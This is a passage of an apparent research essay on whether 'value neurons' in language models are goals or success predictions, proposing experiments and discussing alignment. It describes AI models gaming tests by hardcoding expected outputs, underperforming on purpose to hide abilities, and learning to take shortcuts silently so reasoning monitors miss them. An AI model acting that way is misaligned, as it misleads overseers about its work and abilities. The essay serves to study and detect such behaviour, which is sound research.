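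Distance from the outcome can also matter. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse for half the rats, to get sugar water. A single bout of illness after the sugar water reduced the second action the next day but did not reduce the first action. The first action fell only in rats that had tasted the sugar water again before the test. A model that learns that an answer is no longer wanted might similarly change its last steps sooner than its early planning, so researchers should take readings at several distances from the answer.

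Language models seem to carry old aims forward in some conditions. In *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, researchers switched agents' goals partway through a simulation. The goals the agents stated at the end deviated more from the one they were supposed to have when the earlier phase had lasted longer. That could be a habit or a persistent goal, and repeating the devaluation after short and long first phases would help show which.

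Passing the test does not prove that a model looks ahead. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses an intermediate possibility, the successor representation, which stores how often each later state follows the present one. If M(s, s′) is that stored number and r(s′) is the reward in state s′, then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′).

A system with a successor representation stores predictions of which outcomes follow each action, and values an action by adding up the current worth of the outcomes it expects. It can adjust to a changed reward without planning, but its predictions are out of date when the route to the reward changes. A second version of the test should therefore keep the worth of each outcome the same and change which action leads to it, for example by swapping the buttons that open the geometry and algebra problems. A system that plans will adapt to both changes, one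 that relies on stored action values will adapt to neither, and one with a successor representation will adapt mainly to the change in reward. The system with a successor representation might still count as having a goal, since it chooses by the current worth of the outcomes.

### A useless key in a grid world

Many of these tests would be easier to run on a simple agent whose beliefs researchers can partly read. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid, one move at a time. The model was given the whole grid as text, so it didn't need to explore or remember anything, and the researchers could calculate the best moves exactly.

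The agent did worse on larger grids and on those with more walls. Its performance did not change significantly when Arghal and colleagues rotated or reflected a grid or swapped the start and the goal, which leaves the difficulty the same. In one version, the agent needed a key to open a door on the way, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasteful moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. They suggest that the model has learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

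They also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's hidden states. A two-layer probe classified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. They could then check whether a bad move made sense on the grid the model seemed to represent. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This figure should be read cautiously because two of the four moves in an open grid often bring the agent closer to the goal, so a move can easily count as right. The share fell from 88% in nearly open grids to 37% in mazes.

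A separate decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time from hidden states just after the model had reasoned, compared with 25% by chance. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7% of the time from hidden states before the model reasoned, compared with 0.1% by chance. Larger decoders were not consistently better, which makes it less likely that the decoder was solving the grid itself.

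These experiments don't measure how good the model estimates its position to be. Once researchers had located this model's value neurons, they could use the neurons' activity as that measure. If the activity rose as the agent approached the useless key, that would suggest the model treats reaching the key as progress. If it stayed flat and the agent still walked to the key, something other than the estimate, such as a habit, would be drawing it there. When the probe puts the goal in the wrong square, researchers could check whether the activity is highest near the real goal or near the place where the model seems to represent it.

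The two equally short routes also give the model a choice between equal options. If the reading guides that choice, raising it along the route without the key should weaken the preference for the other route. But changing a single layer may not be enough to test this. Arghal and colleagues replaced hidden states with those from a grid in which they had moved the agent or the goal. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the states in all layers at once, either at the grid tokens or just before the move. Changing a single layer at the tokens where the probes for the map worked had no effect. So if altering value neurons in one layer changes nothing, the reading might still guide the choice.

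### The same solution by somebody else

If value neurons track the model's own chances of success, their activity should depend on whose solution the model is reading. Researchers could give the model half a solution and tell it either that this was its own earlier attempt or that a student wrote it. Both versions should appear in the user's message, because a model's own text normally appears in a different part of the conversation, and that difference in format could by itself alter the hidden state.

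Neurons that only predict success could also give different readings when the same text is attributed to the model and to a student. Suppose the text contains a slip that the model would repair 70% of the time and a student only 20%. An accurate predictor would give 0.7 for the model and 0.2 for the student, so the gap would not establish a goal. Researchers could remove this difference by telling the model that another copy of it wrote the text and will finish it. Equal readings would not rule out a goal, because the model's goal could be that problems are solved correctly, no matter who solves them.

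A more revealing experiment would be a contest in which two solvers get the same problem and the model earns a point only if its rival gets it wrong. Suppose the model is reading the rival's unfinished solution, which has a 0.9 chance of being right. A prediction that the text will end in a correct answer should be 0.9, while an evaluation of the model's own prospects should be at most 0.1.

A forecast of the model's own points would also be low, so researchers would again have to change the value neurons' reading and watch the effect. A competitor who falls behind has reason to drop a slow, safe method for a faster, riskier one. If lowering the reading makes the model switch methods this way in a contest, but carefully recheck its work when it is alone, the model is taking its situation into account when it responds to the estimate. If lowering the reading makes the model write "Wait" in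 both cases, the effect looks more like a reflex.

### Following the signal through training

Xu and colleagues compared which coordinates are value neurons before and after RLVR, but not what the neurons do at each stage. An experiment could measure, at both stages, how accurately the reading predicts success and how much a fixed change in the reading affects what the model does next. If RLVR connects an inherited estimate to decisions, the effect of that change should grow even if the accuracy stays the same.

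*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) offers a precedent from research on grammar. It identifies a small set of neurons that react very differently to similar inputs. It also repeats the same ablation at successive training checkpoints, and the ablation damages the model's grammar as those neurons emerge. Højmark and colleagues cite a more closely related result from Anthropic. In Claude Fable 5, probes distinguish training environments that are easier to cheat from those that are harder, and this distinction grows over training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changes its behaviour and lowers the reward it earns in training.

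To study value neurons, researchers should use both a fixed probe and a newly trained one at every stage of training. If the fixed probe's reading still matches the base model's success rate after RLVR has raised that rate, the signal is left over from pretraining. But training can also move the signal to other coordinates, which would make the fixed probe fail even though the signal still exists. Researchers can check for this on problems where the model's success rate has not changed, because the fixed probe should still be accurate there if the signal has not moved.

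The effect could also grow because RLVR often makes solutions longer, which gives the model more opportunities to turn back. To test this, researchers could train a second copy under a length limit so tight that it usually runs out of room if it starts again. If low readings come to trigger a fresh start only in the copy that has room for one, RLVR has shaped that connection according to whether starting again led to reward. This would satisfy philosophers who define a desire by the function a state has acquired. But the connection could still be a habit, since a rat's habit of pressing a lever also comes from reward, so that copy would still need a devaluation test.

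### A high reading without the result

A model's goal might be to raise the estimate itself rather than to get the right answer. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains. To test for it, researchers could give the model two tools with meaningless names. One tool raises the estimate for the next few hundred tokens without improving the solution, and the other supplies a correct hint. The model tries each tool several times, then chooses between them with no steering applied.

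A model that pursues high readings should take the first tool, and one that pursues correct answers should take the second. Taking the first tool would be surprising, because RLVR doesn't reward high readings and OLMo-2-32B showed no clear tendency to give itself positive valence when Berg and Kaiser let it. But taking the hint is only weak evidence of a goal, since people in the training text also prefer helpful hints and the model could be imitating them.

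Researchers could learn more by giving the model a falsely high reading before a hard problem and testing whether the model removes it. The false reading may well stop the model from checking its work, so a model with the goal of answering correctly should remove it, while one that only gets rid of unpleasant states might leave it alone. For comparison, researchers would need to make random changes to the same coordinates that reduce accuracy by the same amount. If the model removes those changes just as often, it is reacting to damage in general.

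### Controls for every test

Difficulty and length are the most obvious things a success signal could be tracking. Xu and colleagues compared value neurons with question length as predictors of success in four models. Value neurons had a higher average AUC (0.67 against 0.62), but in the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, length did better on both MATH500 (0.77 against 0.71) and ARC (0.65 against 0.63). Every comparison should therefore use items of equal length and equal measured success or, better, different continuations of the same problem.

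Researchers need to repeat the neuron selection because the published settings for the value probe give only one random seed. They could train twenty probes on fresh solutions and count how often each coordinate reaches the top 1%. A coordinate would get there 0.2 times on average by chance, so one that appeared fifteen times would be a stable choice. Unusually large coordinates could also recur, so researchers would still need to compare the selected coordinates with others of the same size.

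Researchers should also fix the probe, the coordinates and the strength of the intervention before seeing the tasks on which they report results. Xu and colleagues limit the probe to its top-ranked coordinates and report the AUC at whichever number of them works best for each model. This inflates the score if the same problems are used to choose the number and compute the score. A probe trained on mathematics and tested on programming would benefit less from the quirks of one benchmark.

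Where ablation is unavoidable, the grammar study *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* has a better control than disabling an equal number of random neurons. It disables enough other neurons to worsen the model's general text prediction as much as disabling the neurons under study does. This control left grammar largely intact but lowered scores on a set of other benchmarks further than disabling the studied neurons did. If value neurons serve reasoning in particular, zeroing them should harm reasoning more, and some other abilities less, than an equally damaging ablation elsewhere.

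The table assumes that researchers have applied these controls.

| Test | Goal reading predicts | Prediction reading predicts | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for some wrong answers | Reading follows truth or payment, whichever the model pursues | Reading follows truth or payment, whichever it forecasts | Whether the model acts on the reading |
| Raise the reading on one of two equal options | Model picks the raised option, at a rate that matches real differences in success | No change, or the change a typical solver would make | Whether the model is choosing or predicting a chooser |
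| Make the outcome worthless | Reading falls, and holding it up preserves the old choice | A forecast of correctness stays the same | A forecast of reward also falls |
| Attribute the solution to a rival | Reading falls as the rival does well | Reading rises as the rival does well | A forecast of the model's own points also falls |
| Follow the signal through training | Its effect on decisions grows where acting on it pays | Its accuracy may change, but its effect need not | Reward builds habits as well as goals |
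| Offer a high reading without the result | Model takes the hint and removes false highs, unless its goal is the reading itself | No preference beyond what the text suggests | People in the training text also prefer useful hints |

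## What does the answer change for AI alignment?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Good behaviour alone doesn't show that a model does so. Suppose two models submit honest solutions to the same programming task. One never considered anything else. The other considered writing the expected test results straight into the code, but decided against it because it thought a grader would catch this. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses examples like these to distinguish reward hacking from reward seeking. A model hacks when it earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. It seeks reward when it reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts accordingly. The second model seeks reward without hacking. It may well cheat once it believes that nobody is checking, and you couldn't tell this from its finished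 program.

### If value neurons belong to a goal

If value neurons represent internal goals, they might reveal such a motive before it leads to bad behaviour. Suppose a model's estimate of success for the shortcut rose when it believed the grader was careless. That rise would be a warning to a user who wants a working program, even if the model had never cheated.

Whether the rise reflects a goal also affects how developers should fix the problem. If the model has only learned that one shortcut is rewarded, it may stop using that shortcut once developers fix the grader. But a model that pursues reward has reason to look for other weaknesses in the grader, so developers would have to change what it pursues.

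The estimate would show how well the model is progressing toward its aim, but not what the aim is. A stranger who sees only a football fan's face cannot tell from one match which team the fan supports, but could work it out from several matches with known scores. To identify the model's aim, developers would likewise need to compare the estimate across many cases in which correctness, reward and the user's approval differ.

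Suppressing the signal would not remove the goal. If a model acts on the signal, a low estimate could lead it to try something else, which could be worse. Xu and colleagues warn that people could manipulate models in unintended ways by intervening on these neurons. This risk is greater under the goal interpretation, because a false estimate could then change what a model chooses to do without impairing its ability to do it.

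### If they only predict success

A signal that only predicts success would still be useful, because models are often poor at reporting their own confidence. Xu and colleagues asked four models to rate their confidence from 0 to 1 before answering, and compared these ratings with estimates from value neurons. Over two benchmarks, the average AUC was 0.52 for the ratings and 0.67 for the neurons. Phi-3.5-mini's ratings on the science questions in ARC scored 0.29, so the model tended to be more confident about questions it then got wrong. The two methods tied at 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500.

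With an AUC of 0.67, the estimate is not accurate enough to settle whether to trust a single answer, but it could help decide which problems should get more computing time or a human check.

Dopamine neurons could help people find faulty steps. Someone reviewing a forty-paragraph solution could start with the paragraph where the predicted drop in value is largest. The neurons' scores already improve guided search, even on GSM8K problems when the probe was trained only on MATH500. Xu and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether changes in the estimate can warn of errors while a solution is still being written.

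On this reading, a high estimate would not be evidence of good motives. A model writing working malware is succeeding at its task, just like a model writing a correct proof. Motives also matter a lot in tasks without an answer key, such as giving advice or negotiating for a user, but Xu and colleagues need a reward signal to train their probes and have not tested the method on open-ended writing.

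### When a model behaves differently in tests

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises a test and behaves differently than it does in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues suggest that gaps between a model's internal value estimates and its visible behaviour might help detect this. They have not tested the idea, and they describe it and related ideas as "hypotheses requiring direct evaluation".

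Suppose a model expects its developers to restrict it if it does well on a test of dangerous chemistry, so it gives wrong answers on purpose. If its value neurons still indicate a 0.9 chance of success, the gap between that estimate and its wrong answers suggests that the model is hiding an ability. But whether this gap appears depends on what the neurons track.

| What the neurons track | Estimate while the model fails on purpose |
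|---|---|
| How easy the question is for a model of this ability | High |
| Whether this model will in fact answer correctly | Low |
| Progress towards the model's own aim | High once the wrong answer is under way |

When a model is about to fail on purpose, the state value is close to zero. A perfect estimate of state value would therefore match the behaviour, leaving no gap between the two to detect. The method can work only if the neurons either respond mainly to difficulty, which makes them imperfect predictors, or are part of a goal.

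Overconfidence also produces high estimates before wrong answers. Suppose a model fails 20 questions on purpose and gets another 200 wrong by accident. If its estimate of success is high for all 20 deliberate failures and for 60 of the accidents, only a quarter of the 80 wrong answers with high estimates are deliberate. Developers could measure how often high estimates precede wrong answers on harmless questions of similar difficulty, where the model has no reason to fail on purpose. A much higher rate on the chemistry test would make deliberate failure a more likely explanation.

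### The cost of each mistake

Researchers who mistake a prediction for a goal may raise a false alarm. They might reject or retrain a model because its estimate of success tracks reward, when the model has only learned what the grader accepts. False reassurance would be more serious. If the estimate tracks correct answers, developers might conclude that the model wants to be right, even though a model with quite different motives could make the same prediction. They might then give the model access to systems they would otherwise have withheld from it.

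Even if value neurons only predict success, the model could still have goals. A goal of pleasing the user or finishing quickly might involve coordinates that do not help predict a correct answer, so the value probe would miss them. For example, researchers who studied Gemma-3-27B's preferences, without looking for value neurons, found a direction that controls its choice between tasks.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motives that concern doing well in training, and reward seeking is only one of them. One type of model chooses actions for the reward they bring over a whole training episode, and another chooses each action for the return on that action alone. The essay does not treat reward seeking as special, and says the motives of real models will probably be less clear-cut than any of these types. An experiment that ruled out one motive would not rule out the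 others.

Failing to detect a goal would matter because models already misbehave in ways that such a goal could explain. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that, to score well, current systems routinely write test answers into their code, train on the test set and play down problems. It describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of a model motivated by its scores. Some of it may need no such motive. Meinke's example of hacking without reward seeking is a game-playing agent that earned a high reward by spinning its boat in circles, although it had no concept of reward.

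Developers should therefore give evidence from value neurons more weight as a reason to suspect a model than as a reason to trust it. A false alarm would lead them to run further tests and perhaps give up a useful model, whereas they may discover a missed goal only after the model has acted on it.

### What training can do to a signal

Xu and colleagues suggest that their probes could also guide further training. A developer might reward a model for every step that raises the probe's estimate, since a single reward at the end doesn't show which steps helped. But the estimate may stop being informative once training rewards it, because the model can learn to raise it without changing what it measures.

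Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect on written reasoning. In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

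If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones increased from about 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have thought the model was improving.

In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but weaker evidence about the shortcuts themselves, which might have become more common without the penalty. Dragan and Popa (2026) present the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

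A model can learn this kind of silence without intending to hide anything. Suppose using a shortcut adds 0.3 to the reward and mentioning it subtracts 0.2. The model then gains 0.1 if it mentions the shortcut and 0.3 if it doesn't. Training strengthens behaviour that gets more reward, so it favours the silent shortcut over both the open one and an honest attempt.

Value neurons could lose their usefulness in the same way. Suppose sound solutions have an average estimate of 0.8 and faulty ones 0.3, and developers start to reward high estimates. The model can earn this reward by reasoning better, but also by producing hidden states that the probe scores highly, perhaps by writing in a more confident tone. If every solution ends up with an estimate of 0.9, the average has risen but the AUC has fallen to 0.5. Similarly, if developers penalised the model when its estimate followed reward instead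 of correctness, they might remove the warning sign without changing the model's motive.

If the signal were damaged on mathematics problems, researchers could train a new probe on new solutions, which would work if the hidden state still contained the information. Nobody has an answer key for a model's motives, so a damaged signal of them would be much harder to repair. Developers who hope to use value neurons as a monitor should keep them out of the training reward. Using the neurons' estimates to choose between finished models would also favour models that happen to score well on the probe, though this pressure is much weaker.

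An internal monitor would be particularly valuable for models that can control their written reasoning. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at this, and that nobody knew this at the model's release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist.

### Why newer models need their own tests

Training may also create goals in newer models that older ones lack. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait, such as a habit of reasoning about the grader, more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

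A toy calculation illustrates how variety could have this effect. Let p be the share of attempts in which a model reasons about its grader, R_g the average reward on those attempts, and R_n the average reward on the others. The overall average is

p R_g + (1 − p) R_n,

which increases with p whenever R_g is greater than R_n. Suppose R_g is 0.6. If the model makes 1,000 attempts at one kind of task, it may learn the task so well that R_n reaches 0.9, and reasoning about the grader no longer pays. If the same 1,000 attempts cover a hundred kinds of task, the model gets only ten attempts at each, and R_n may stay at 0.4. Asking what the grader wants still pays, and because the habit is useful in every task, the model can improve at it throughout.

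The same reasoning applies to harmless general habits, such as checking arithmetic, so varied training won't necessarily produce a reward seeker. But it does give researchers a reason to repeat their measurements on larger models trained on a wider range of tasks. They might find a goal in such a model even if they find only a prediction in the models Xu and colleagues studied, none of which has more than 32 billion parameters.

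Evidence of reward seeking already differs between models. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided more with its grader at later stages of training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The difference could come from how the two models were trained or from how well the method works on each. Olmo 3's developers have published versions from before and after RLVR, so researchers could also use them to test whether RLVR changes how much value neurons influence the model's choices.
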